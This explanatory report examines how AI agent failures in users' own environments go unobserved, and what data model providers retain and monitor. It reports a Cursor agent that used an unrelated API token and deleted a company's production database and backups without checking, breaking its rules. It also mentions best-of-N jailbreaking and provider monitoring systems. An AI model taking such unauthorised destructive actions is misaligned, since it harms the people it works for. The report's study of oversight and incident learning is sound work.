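# Unobserved AI agent failures in users' own environments and the limits of shared learning

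## Where AI agents run and who could learn from their failures

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it take actions such as running commands, editing files and calling online services. People now use agents to write software, change cloud servers, manage email and make payments. Much of this happens on users' own computers, in private code repositories and inside company systems, where the firms that build the agents see little. When an agent deletes the wrong data there, other people can learn from the mistake only if someone notices it, works out what happened and tells someone who can act on it.

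### The loop of model, harness and tools

An agent consists mainly of a model, the neural network that generates text, and a harness, the ordinary software around it. The harness passes the model its task, carries out its tool calls and asks the user for permission. Anthropic makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code. Its documentation describes Claude Code as "the harness" and Claude as "the model inside it."

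The model and harness usually run on different machines. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness, on the user's computer, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on the local setup (such as the current folder) and the user's request. It sends this prompt to a server that runs the model. The model generates either a closing message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The harness runs any requested call on the user's machine, adds the output to the prompt and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model generates a message with no further tool call. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

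The text passes through the server, while the effects stay on the user's machine or in whatever service the command reached. If an agent runs a script that empties a database table and prints "done", the server receives the command and the word "done" but not the state of the table. The server also may not keep what it receives. Codex resends the whole conversation at every round, partly so that OpenAI can serve customers who have zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider does not store prompts and outputs after returning the reply, apart from stated exceptions.

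According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code can access the project files on the user's machine and run any command that the user could run from the terminal. It saves each message, tool call and result in a file on the user's own disk, and it copies a file before editing it so that the user can undo the change. These copies cannot undo changes to a remote database.

### Who could fix what

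Five parties can make the next failure less likely. The model provider trains and serves the model, so it can change the model's general habits, such as how readily it takes a destructive step without asking. The product developer builds the harness, writes the system prompt (standing instructions that accompany every request), chooses the tools and decides when the agent has to stop and ask. It may be the same company as the model provider, as with Codex and Claude Code, or a different one, as with Cursor, a coding agent that runs models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Since version 3.6, Cursor has offered three settings for terminal commands. By default, commands outside a permitted list run in a sandbox (a sealed-off part of the machine) when possible, and otherwise go to a classifier that allows or blocks them. A stricter setting limits the agent to the list, with some allowance for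 sandboxed commands. The third, "Run Everything", is an auto-run mode, in which the agent acts without asking for approval of each step.

The maker of a connected service, such as a cloud host or a payment company, may not have helped build the agent, but it decides what each access key can do and whether deletions take effect immediately. The deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work, controls which keys and data the agent can reach and where the backups are. The user writes the task, chooses the approval setting and can interrupt the agent. In a small firm, the deployer and the user may be the same person.

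Often more than one party could have prevented the same failure. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt 96 publicly reported incidents offline. They paired each with a control that lacked only the environmental feature blamed in the original account, such as a test suite that shares a database with the live site. Agents built on five current models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard in place, and in at most 1% without it. Either a safer environment or a model that always behaved as these models did in most of their runs would have prevented nearly all of these mistakes. The experiment tests the cause named in a news story or company post, though, and cannot recover what happened in the original session.

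### Incidents, near misses and evidence

An agent incident is an event in which an agent's action causes harm, though definitions differ. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) includes harm that the use of an agent causes indirectly. Wang and colleagues require an action through a tool, and also count cases in which an attacker merely achieves a goal against a victim. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, through luck or a late intervention. For example, if an agent tries to wipe a live database but its key has expired, the data stays intact and quite possibly nobody investigates. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, would class this as a "hazard", an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

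Two kinds of record can preserve what happened. Telemetry is data that software automatically sends back to its maker during use. A transcript is the full record of a session: prompts, model outputs, tool calls and their results. Ezell and colleagues say an investigator would also want documentation of the system, including the exact model version, and information about the tools, including how the agent got access to them. No one party is likely to have all of this, since the developer knows how it built the system and what it changed recently, while the user knows which accounts the agent could use and what else was on the machine.

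Attribution means establishing that an agent caused a failure, and identifying the model and the product. It can go wrong even in well-publicised cases. According to one headline, an AI agent deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. Wang and colleagues found this case while checking 253 incident records against the most detailed sources they could open. Only two records conflicted with their sources outright, but another 76 needed a correction, usually to a number, a date or the name of the model. A wrong model name is a serious problem for a provider trying to find the fault.

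### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicle records. On Friday 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a test version of the software that customers do not use. The founder described what happened on the social network X the next day. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent ran into a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. It looked for an API token, a string of characters that proves software has permission to use a service, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it could also be used to delete volumes.

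The agent deleted the volume with a single command. The volume held the live production database, and Railway kept the volume's backups in the same place, so the command erased both in nine seconds. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had records of them. Crane spent the day helping those firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

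The public learned of this because Crane posted about it. Leib (2026) reported for ABC News, in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, that the post drew more than 6.8 million views within days. Press coverage followed, and then incident databases added entries. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* is based on three press articles. The OECD's incident monitor has a machine-written entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), which classes the case as an incident rather than a hazard because the harm had already occurred. If Crane had kept quiet, knowledge of the failure might well have stayed with PocketOS, its customers and Railway.

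The evidence was spread across several companies. PocketOS could see the damage and had the agent's session, its own project rules and the file that contained the token. Cursor had the design of the harness and, according to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, every request goes through its backend, which builds the final prompt. It is less clear how much Anthropic had. Cursor sends prompts and code context to the model's provider, but the provider may not store them when Cursor's Privacy Mode is on, which is the default for teams. Crane did not say which setting PocketOS used.

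Railway had the delete request itself. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on the company's blog, Abdelwahab explained that the request was valid and that Railway's system carried it out as it would a command from a person or an automated script. The post doesn't suggest that Railway could have told from the request alone that an agent had sent it.

Railway also knew things that PocketOS did not. Crane believed that the newest recoverable backup was three months old, and more than 30 hours after the deletion he was still waiting to hear whether Railway could recover anything newer. But Railway kept separate disaster backups off-site, and the ordinary backups only looked unavailable in the customer's dashboard. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Leib that the company restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. The two companies also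 disagreed about the token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offered narrower ones, down to a single environment within a project, but conceded that the setup process had not made the choice obvious.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent "confessed" that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had broken the rules it was under. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* rightly warns against treating this as testimony, because a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and from the conversation so far, and models can be sycophantic. The harness sends the conversation back to the model with a new question, and the model generates an answer that fits. The answer may well be accurate about which commands the agent ran,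 since those are in the conversation, but it is weak evidence of what caused the agent to run them. The rule the agent quoted, against destructive commands that the user had not requested, is easier to check, and Crane found it consistent with Cursor's documented system prompt.

### From a failure to a lesson

One hopeful view of AI risk is that small accidents will teach developers to prevent large ones. Something like this happens in aviation, healthcare and heavy industry, where, as Ezell and colleagues note, formal systems collect detailed data on accidents and near misses so that investigators can find causes and patterns. For AI agents, this depends on developers hearing about the small accidents. They may not need to hear about all of them, because every copy of a model has the same weights and one well-documented case might reveal a fault in the rest. But at least one case has to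 reach developers, and it must pass several steps to get there.

| Step | What has to happen | In the PocketOS case |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | Someone sees that something has gone wrong | Crane knew within ten minutes |
| Attributed | Someone establishes that an agent did it, and which model and product | Crane named Cursor and Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Reported or recorded automatically | A person tells a party able to act, or software sends a record | Crane wrote to Railway's chief executive publicly on X |
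| Received with usable evidence | The right party gets enough detail to look for the cause | Crane published the delete command and described the token |
| Examined | Someone looks for the cause | Railway traced the deletion to an old route into its system that had no delay |
| Fixed | A party changes something | Railway now holds such deletions for 48 hours, with an undo |
| Shared | Others exposed to the same fault hear of it | Crane's post, the press and Railway's blog spread the news |

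The fix in the table came from Railway alone. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part when it reported the data's recovery in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Either company may have examined the case privately. Still, the same failure can lead to a fix at one company while the learning process stops early at another. Railway's delay protects volumes at Railway but doesn't address an agent's tendency to look for a stray key.

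The PocketOS case was also easy to notice. In September, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported another case that was presumably easy to notice, in which Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Automatic recording can in principle work without a user noticing the failure, because telemetry may reach the product developer before anyone at the deployer has seen the damage. Someone then has to find the failure among many ordinary sessions.

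Users can misjudge what caused an agent's failure and also lack the evidence a vendor needs to investigate it. In *Cross-tenant / cross-user session bleed*, a post on Cursor's support forum, canardleteer reported what looked like a leak of another customer's session. Cursor replied that the model had made up the unrelated text and that no data had leaked. The user had noticed a real fault and reported it to the right company, but Cursor wanted it to happen again before looking more closely. It asked the user to send the conversation's ID if it did and, if possible, to switch Privacy Mode off before recreating the problem.

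Sharing is the last step, and the one that reaches people who have not yet had the accident. Railway customer sungkhum read Crane's post and asked on the company's forum, in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, whether Railway planned to change anything. Another participant who had read the post had already added an extra backup.

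## What data reaches the developer from a user's machine

When an agent on someone's laptop uses a hosted model, meaning one that runs on the provider's servers, some of what happens on the laptop passes through the provider's systems. For example, if the agent deletes a folder it should have left alone, the provider's systems have already handled the delete command, perhaps before the user has read it.

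The provider can still know very little. It may not have stored the text, or its staff may not have permission to read it. The request may be one of millions, with nothing to connect it to the ones before and after. The text also may not show what happened once the command ran. How many of these gaps apply depends on the product, the contract and a few settings that most users have probably never looked at.

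### What Claude Code sends

As of late May 2026, Claude Code sends two kinds of telemetry besides prompts and outputs, according to *Data usage* in Anthropic's documentation for the tool. Operational metrics, such as response times, reliability and usage patterns, go to Anthropic and don't include code or file paths. Error logs go to Sentry, an outside error-tracking service. Users can switch off either one.

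Anthropic can use this telemetry to see that a new release is slow or keeps crashing. But it is a poor way to find a mistaken deletion, because the delete command runs quickly and returns no error. Without file paths, clearing a temporary folder and wiping someone's photographs would probably look the same.

More detailed data reaches Anthropic only if the user sends it or agrees to its upload. The `/feedback` command sends the full conversation, including code, and Anthropic keeps it for five years. Claude Code also sometimes asks "How is Claude doing this session?" The answer records only a rating, but Claude Code may then ask whether Anthropic can look at the transcript. If the user agrees, it uploads the conversation, the transcripts of any subagents (agents started by the main one) and the raw session log from the disk. It first removes text that matches known patterns for keys and tokens,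 but it uploads source code and file contents unchanged. Anthropic keeps these uploads for up to six months and says it will not train on them.

The request for a transcript seems to be fairly new, since Anthropic's *Data policies*, the October 2025 version of the same documentation, doesn't mention it. At that time, the feedback command was called `/bug`, and the metrics went to Statsig, an outside analytics service. An ordinary user therefore has one more way to share a whole session than a year ago. But it only helps if the survey happens to appear in a session where the agent failed and the user has already noticed the failure.

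Claude Code keeps the transcripts in plain text on the user's disk for 30 days by default, and they may well be the best record anyone has. They may expire before anyone notices the damage, for example if it is only discovered at the end of a quarter. They are also stored in the user's home folder, so a deletion that sweeps through that folder can erase the transcript that recorded it.

Many companies use Claude through cloud services such as Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry instead of buying it directly from Anthropic. On all three, Claude Code's metrics, error logs and `/feedback` command are off by default. A developer at such a company who wants to report a bad deletion to Anthropic may find that the built-in command doesn't work.

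Two small data flows remain on: the satisfaction survey and a safety check in which Claude Code sends Anthropic the name of each website it is about to fetch, but not the full address or the contents of the page. Since version 2.1.126, the metrics are also on by default if the platform that hosts Claude Code sets a particular option.

Defaults vary even within one company's products. When a customer connects the Claude Desktop app to one of these clouds, the app sends conversation content only to the cloud service, but it sends crash reports and product analytics to Anthropic unless the customer turns them off.

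### Who keeps the text, and who may read it

For people on Anthropic's consumer plans, retention depends mostly on whether they allow Anthropic to train models on their data. If they don't, Anthropic keeps their Claude Code sessions for 30 days. If they do, it may keep the data for up to five years, in a form that Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* describes as de-identified. Anthropic says the material available for training then includes the entire related conversation, which is about as much as an investigator could get from text alone.

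How long Anthropic keeps business customers' data is less clear. The Claude Code documentation from May gives 30 days as the standard period. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* promises deletion within 30 days of inputs and outputs sent through the API, the interface that lets customers' software use Claude. But Anthropic's *API and data retention*, as it stood on 4 December 2026, says that Anthropic doesn't retain conversation content by default, except for its most capable models. These statements are compatible if 30 days is only an outer limit. Either way, a company that discovers a loss after three weeks can't count on Anthropic still having the text.

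Some businesses have zero data retention. As of late November 2026, Anthropic offered this for Claude Code on its Enterprise plan only to qualifying accounts, and had to switch it on separately for each organisation. Even then, Anthropic may keep text to comply with the law or combat misuse, and it may hold a session flagged as a policy violation for up to two years.

That exception captures suspected attacks, but it is not much use for learning from accidents, most of which leave no record. An agent that wipes its own user's files during a routine task has usually not helped anyone break Anthropic's usage policy, so there is no particular reason for a misuse detector to flag the session.

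Zero retention also has gaps at the customer's end. It applies only to requests made through the organisation's own account, so it doesn't cover sessions where a developer signs in with a personal account. Two colleagues using the same agent on the same code can therefore leave the provider with very different amounts of evidence.

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30-day data retention for its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models and which now include Claude Fable 5 and its successors. The requirement generally overrides older zero-retention arrangements. It is in dispute, and Axios reported in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) that OpenAI has previewed a safety system meant to work without retention.

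A developer's staff may not be allowed to read the user data it stores. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains the terms for customers who previously had zero retention. By default, no Anthropic employee can read these customers' stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can get access through a controlled route, for example when an automated system flags content for potential harm, and a tamper-proof log records every access. The stated purpose is to find patterns of misuse that show up only across many requests. The published process doesn't provide for engineers to search the data for accidental deletions.

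Anthropic can most freely use sessions from individuals who have agreed to training, many of whom are presumably working on small projects of their own. It has the least access to sessions at companies with strict contracts, where an agent is more likely to be able to reach a production database or customer records.

Anthropic's Compliance API lets an organisation's security and legal teams retrieve records of how staff use Claude. In August 2026 Anthropic extended it to Claude Code sessions on users' machines. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes a single transcript for each session, held on Anthropic's servers, containing prompts, responses and tool activity. Anthropic stores the transcripts for six years by default. The feature is in beta for Enterprise customers and excludes sessions on Bedrock, Vertex AI and Foundry, as well as sessions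 under zero retention.

According to Anthropic's API reference for local sessions, each record identifies the session and the user, and gives the times of the first and last model calls that Anthropic still holds. So for its own products, Anthropic can link together requests from a laptop. But it built this record for the customer. If the customer's compliance team finds a bad deletion in the record, it can restrict the agent's keys or improve the backups. The team can't retrain the model, and Anthropic may never learn what it found.

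Recording also has to be on before the failure happens. Anthropic's *Visibility*, a lesson for administrators, warns that nobody can later fill in the periods when it was off, and adds that "a record no one reviews isn't actually a control". A company can also build its own record. Anthropic's *Monitoring* explains that Claude Code can export metrics and tool activity through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for this kind of data. By default the export contains operational data but not the text of prompts, which the company has to opt in to include.

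### Cursor, Codex, Copilot and Gemini

Other coding agents, such as Google's Gemini CLI, which runs in the terminal, show a similar split between individuals and organisations. On the free tier, Google collects prompts, related code, the model's output, code edits, feature usage and feedback, according to a reply on Google's developer forum, *Gemini CLI free tier privacy policy*. For paid use, Google's *Terms of Service and Privacy Notice* stated in November 2025 that prompts, answers and related code "are not collected". Google's servers still have to process a prompt to answer it, so this promise can only cover what happens to the text afterwards. In August 2026, the terms still depended on how the user signed in, according to Google's *License, Terms of Service, and Privacy Notices*.

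Under GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (March 2026), the company can train models on individual users' interactions with Copilot, its coding assistant, unless they opt out. These interactions include prompts, suggestions and code snippets. GitHub doesn't train on the code stored in private repositories, but a prompt or snippet may come from work inside one. The change doesn't apply to accounts that an organisation provides.

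Vendors instead give organisations ways to monitor their own agents. In July, GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) announced that some enterprise customers could send prompts, responses and tool calls from all Copilot clients, including the terminal client, to a logging system of their choice. They can also fetch the last 48 hours of data on demand. OpenAI's *Governance* says Codex customers can export the text of prompts and responses, along with who ran a task, when, and on which model. These records, like those from Anthropic's Compliance API, are mainly for the deployer.

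When other companies build agents on OpenAI's API, OpenAI can keep data in two separate stores. OpenAI's *Your data*, as it stood in November 2026, describes abuse-monitoring logs that may contain prompts and responses and that OpenAI keeps for up to 30 days by default. The Responses API, one of its developer interfaces, also stores response data for at least 30 days by default. Customers can apply for zero data retention, which keeps their content out of the monitoring logs and turns off the second store. Some features still store data even then, such as the one that saves whole conversations for later use. An investigator would therefore need to know both the contract terms and which features the product developer had used.

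Cursor sits between the user and the model providers. When a user turns Privacy Mode off, Cursor may store prompts, code and editor actions and use them to train its own models. For accounts created on or after 15 October 2025, it may also share prompts and limited telemetry with the selected model's provider. Even with Privacy Mode on, model providers may store conversations that their abuse detectors flag.

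Cursor's zero-retention agreements have two more exceptions. The first applies when users supply their own API key and pay the model provider directly. According to Cursor's *Privacy and data*, the provider's own policy then applies instead. A user might well choose this option for more control and end up with the provider keeping their data for longer. The second exception is for models whose providers require data retention. Cursor leaves these models off until an administrator approves them.

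### Models that run on the user's own hardware

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, so that other people can run it themselves. When someone runs such a model on their own computer, the prompts, commands and results can stay on that machine, in which case the developer receives none of them. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) makes this point in discussing a New York law that regulates the developers of the largest models. It argues that reporting should extend across the whole chain of companies involved in deployment, because the developers of open-weight models have trouble observing incidents.

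The maker of the harness may still receive some data. Cline is an open-source coding agent that works with many models. According to Cline, its telemetry contains no code, file contents or prompts unless the user gets the model through Cline's own services. If the user runs a local model, Cline could therefore learn that someone had used the product, but not what the agent had deleted. The user can also turn this telemetry off.

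Many people who use an open-weight model rent it from a hosting company instead of running it at home. The host processes their text, as Anthropic or OpenAI would, but the company that trained the model still doesn't receive it. The host may be able to see a failure but probably has little reason to look for one, and it can't correct the original weights for everyone else.

### One deletion in four configurations

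Suppose a user asks an agent to delete some old build files. The agent runs a recursive delete, which removes a folder and everything inside it, but runs it on a folder one level too high. Auto-run mode is on, so nobody approves the command, and the command prints no output. The agent reports that the cleanup is complete. The user discovers the loss a week later, and during that week nobody sends feedback and no automated system flags the session.

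The table compares four ways this could have happened. It assumes default settings unless otherwise noted, and that neither the enterprise nor the Bedrock customer was using a Covered Model. "Model maker" means Anthropic in the first three columns and whoever trained the open-weight model in the last.

| A week later | Claude Code, consumer plan | Claude Code, enterprise with zero retention | Claude Code through Amazon Bedrock | Cline with a local open-weight model |
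|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who processed the command | Anthropic | Anthropic | Amazon | The user's computer |
| Text still with the model maker | Yes | No | No | No |
| Model maker can link the requests | Yes | No text left to link | No | No |
| Model maker may train on the session | Only if the user allows it | No | No | No |
| Metrics sent to the model maker | Yes, without file paths | Yes, without file paths | No | No |
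| Other possible records | The laptop | The laptop and the company's own logs | The laptop, the company's own logs and perhaps Amazon | The laptop |
| Model maker knows the files are gone | No | No | No | No |

On the consumer plan, Anthropic has enough data to suspect a mistake. The stored text contains both the request to clear out build files and a command that names a different folder, but a person or program has to compare the two. The text also doesn't establish whether the user had a backup or whether the folder contained anything that mattered.

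If the developer had returned to the same session the next morning and typed that a month of work was missing, Anthropic would have received the complaint in the same transcript as the command that caused the loss. A user's angry follow-up may be the best sign of failure in the whole transcript. But people who discover the damage in another program, or days later, may have no reason to return to the conversation.

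With zero retention, the text is gone from Anthropic's servers, but usage statistics are exempt and may remain. Anthropic could use them to tell that a session took place. The transcript on the developer's laptop should last about another three weeks, unless the deletion removed it. If the company had used Claude Fable 5.2 with retention switched on, Anthropic would still have the text after a week, subject to the restrictions on human access described above.

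The Bedrock column doesn't apply to every cloud. On Bedrock, Amazon is the data processor, the party that handles the data on the customer's behalf. The 30-day requirement still applies to Covered Models there, but the stored text stays with Amazon. In Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic is the data processor. Google Cloud offers two versions of Claude, one managed by Google and one by Anthropic. Two companies that both use Claude "through the cloud" could therefore leave Anthropic with quite different records.

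Anthropic would be able to see more of what happened if the agent had run on Anthropic's machines. Claude Code on the web copies the user's repository to a virtual machine that Anthropic manages, and sends all outgoing traffic through a proxy that logs it for audit. Anthropic's equipment then holds the files as well as the conversation, so it could in principle hold evidence of the damage too. This accident would also be less serious there, because the agent works on a copy.

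### What a million tool calls could show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) illustrates how much a provider can learn when it does have text to analyse. Researchers randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API. They used Claude to rate each call for risk and autonomy on scales from 1 to 10, and to judge whether a human was involved and whether the action could be undone.

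About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A human seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

The first two figures are probably too high. The researchers found that Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so they treat the estimates as upper bounds. There may also be errors the other way, since a customer's staff might review an agent's work at a later stage that never appears in the API traffic. Apparent human involvement was lower for harder work, at 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones.

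The 0.8% figure is only partly reassuring. It still amounts to about 8,000 calls in the sample, and it isn't a failure rate, because most irreversible actions are presumably intended and actions that look reversible can do lasting damage. In the PocketOS case, whether anyone could undo the deletion depended on off-site Railway backups that even the customer didn't know about, so a classifier could not have determined from the command whether the deletion was reversible.

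A bigger limitation was that Anthropic had no reliable way to group API requests into sessions, because customers build their agents in many different ways and the company sees only the separate requests. Claude could consider the conversation up to each call, but the researchers couldn't follow what came next. If the sample included an agent deleting a database table, it would not show the agent's later attempts to restore it.

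The researchers also could not always tell whether an action was real. They could not determine whether the financial trades that Claude ordered went through, and they believed that many apparent data thefts were security tests. This makes it harder to find incidents by searching API traffic, because testing an agent on a fake database can produce much the same text as losing a real one.

The researchers could see more in Claude Code, since Anthropic makes the harness and can link the requests. For example, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and that share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted around 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January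 2026.

Interruptions reach Anthropic without anyone filing a report. The most common reason for them, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. They are at best a rough guide to failure, because in 7% of cases people stopped the agent when they had already got enough help, and an agent can delete the wrong folder before anyone has time to interrupt. Still, a company that can follow whole sessions can collect this kind of signal at scale. A later Anthropic study covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people.

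Privacy protections limited what the February study could find. The researchers couldn't read the underlying conversations, and their system dropped any group of similar actions that involved too few tool calls or too few customers. This cutoff is reasonable, since an unusual task may reveal which company is behind it, but it would also remove a strange failure at one small firm from the results, even if Anthropic had the full text on its servers.

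## Monitoring private sessions while protecting customers' data

In 2026, Anthropic and its business customers disagreed over whether a model provider should keep the text of private sessions. Anthropic wanted the text mainly to detect attacks. The dispute led to new ways of monitoring sessions without the provider's staff reading them, and some of these methods might also help find accidents.

### The dispute over 30-day retention

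On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only approved partners can use. Anthropic required all of the models' prompts and outputs to be kept for at least 30 days, even for customers with zero data retention. At the time, Anthropic's *Covered Models* offered these customers no exemption, though they could keep using older models without retention. *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explained that some attacks can be seen only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards.

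Anthropic's staff could read a conversation only if it had been flagged for potential serious harm or if the customer asked in writing. In the launch post, Anthropic also promised not to train new Claude models on the retained text or use it for "any non-safety-related purpose". A commenter quoted that promise in a forum thread started by lebovic, *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, but wasn't reassured. Anthropic had promised deletion after 30 days only in "almost all cases", and with a coding agent "all traffic" can mean the entire codebase.

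Large customers objected too. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that financial institutions, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models, and that Microsoft had restricted its internal use. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic had predicted that the retention requirement would be unpopular and might hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow, but called it essential for detecting sophisticated attacks.

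OpenAI didn't follow, and on 19 August its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across requests without giving OpenAI staff access to the text. The next day, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic's technical staff posted that Anthropic had been developing something similar with more than 100 customers, according to The Stack. Aaron Levie, who runs the file-storage company Box, had already told investors that Anthropic would probably change course because "they'll see it in the revenue", as quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*.

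On 1 September, Anthropic announced its own system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers hold the monitoring data in their own cloud storage. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 with zero retention. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 23 November that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

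Anthropic has not dropped the retention requirement, despite Willing's headline. As of 24 November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still set a default minimum of 30 days for Fable and Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 on every platform that offers them. Anthropic then deletes the text unless it is part of a safety investigation or must be kept by law.

The temporary exemption lets eligible customers use the three Fable models with zero retention for internal business applications. Some products built on Claude may extend it to their business customers. Anthropic's real-time misuse classifiers still check the traffic, and Anthropic can change or withdraw the exemption. A business using Fable 5.2 in December 2026 could therefore be under ordinary retention, temporary zero retention or the new safeguards, and an accident would leave different evidence in each case.

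### Reasons for secrecy and reasons for retention

Many customers hold information that is subject to tight rules about who may see it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives the examples of privileged legal material, non-public information and drug-safety reports. Legal privilege protects confidential communications between lawyers and their clients, and showing them to an outsider can put that protection at risk. A business that adds another company to store its data may also have to notify all its own customers and update their contracts.

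Agents may also send their provider trade secrets, such as the source code a software company sells or a laboratory's unpublished research. Even if the provider promises not to train on this text, someone could steal it or a court could order the provider to hand it over. Deleting the text immediately removes most of that risk.

The case for retaining customers' data is that an attacker can split an attack into harmless-looking pieces. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave Axios the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a real operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials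 between sessions. Monitoring also benefits customers, since some attackers use credentials stolen from Anthropic's enterprise customers.

I find both cases persuasive, but they conflict less than they seemed to in June.

To detect an attack that takes days, someone has to keep records for days, but it doesn't have to be the model provider. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information. It is less clear how well customer-held records work against an attacker who uses several customers' accounts, because each customer's text is stored separately.

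### How each kind of monitoring works

Under ordinary retention, Anthropic or the cloud host stores the prompts and outputs, and automated systems analyse them together. If a system flags a conversation, an approved reviewer can open it and read the user's request, the agent's commands and any output they returned. This gives the provider more evidence than any of the alternatives.

Anthropic also has a way to study many conversations without anyone reading them. Tamkin and colleagues described this system in *Clio* (2024), and it works in several steps:

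1. Claude reads each conversation and writes short answers to set questions, such as what the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
2. Another model converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and an algorithm groups answers whose numbers are close together.
3. Claude reads samples from each group and writes a title and description, again without private details.
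4. The system drops groups with too few conversations or users, and Claude checks the remaining descriptions for anything that could identify someone.
5. Claude arranges the groups into a hierarchy, so that an analyst can move from a broad subject to narrower ones.

The analyst sees the descriptions and the size of each group. Clio is good at showing common patterns, including ones nobody thought to search for. It is much less useful for finding out why a particular agent deleted a database, because it often removes the details that would explain the failure. It also works from the text of sessions, so it can't analyse those the provider never stored.

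Enterprise Frontier Safeguards keeps prompts and outputs in storage that the customer controls, such as an Amazon S3 account. The customer can encrypt them with its own keys, decide who has access and log every access. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic. Wells Fargo, which helped to shape the design, says "we keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection". On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed version of Claude, the cloud company runs the detection instead.

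When the system finds a worrying pattern, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which according to Pogorelec contains neither prompts nor responses. The customer's security team can retrieve the Safety Case from storage or feed it into its existing security alert software, then look up the underlying conversations itself. Staff at Anthropic and the cloud company can't read those conversations. Anthropic charges nothing for the service, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage and data transfer.

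OpenAI's Private Safety Processing also leaves the text with the customer, but it sends OpenAI a limited alert. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by the consultancy Convective, summarises OpenAI's technical guide. The system selects interactions that a safety classifier refers or a sampling policy picks. It encrypts each prompt and response and writes them to the customer's storage, where the customer must keep them for 30 days, after which they expire. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to each record's location, so automated systems can examine related records together.

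If these systems find a risk, OpenAI learns its category and severity, while the customer receives the full alert. The customer can share the text, for example to appeal a decision. OpenAI is also developing a version in which it stores the text, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. An accident, such as a mistaken deletion, may leave no record in this system if no classifier refers it and the sampling policy doesn't pick it.

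Customers can also export logs and monitor them themselves. Anthropic lists ready-made connections between its Compliance API and other companies' security and compliance products. A customer can set its own rules, such as an alert whenever an agent deletes more than 1,000 files, and compare the agent's commands with database logs, backups and staff complaints, which the model provider would not normally have. The customer's own logs may therefore be the best place to detect an accident, if someone at the company sets up the rules and reads the alerts.

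### Can these systems find accidents?

Anthropic and OpenAI mostly present their new systems as defences against misuse. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards looks for signs of serious misuse, including stolen credentials and attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and an agent's mistaken deletion shows none of these signs.

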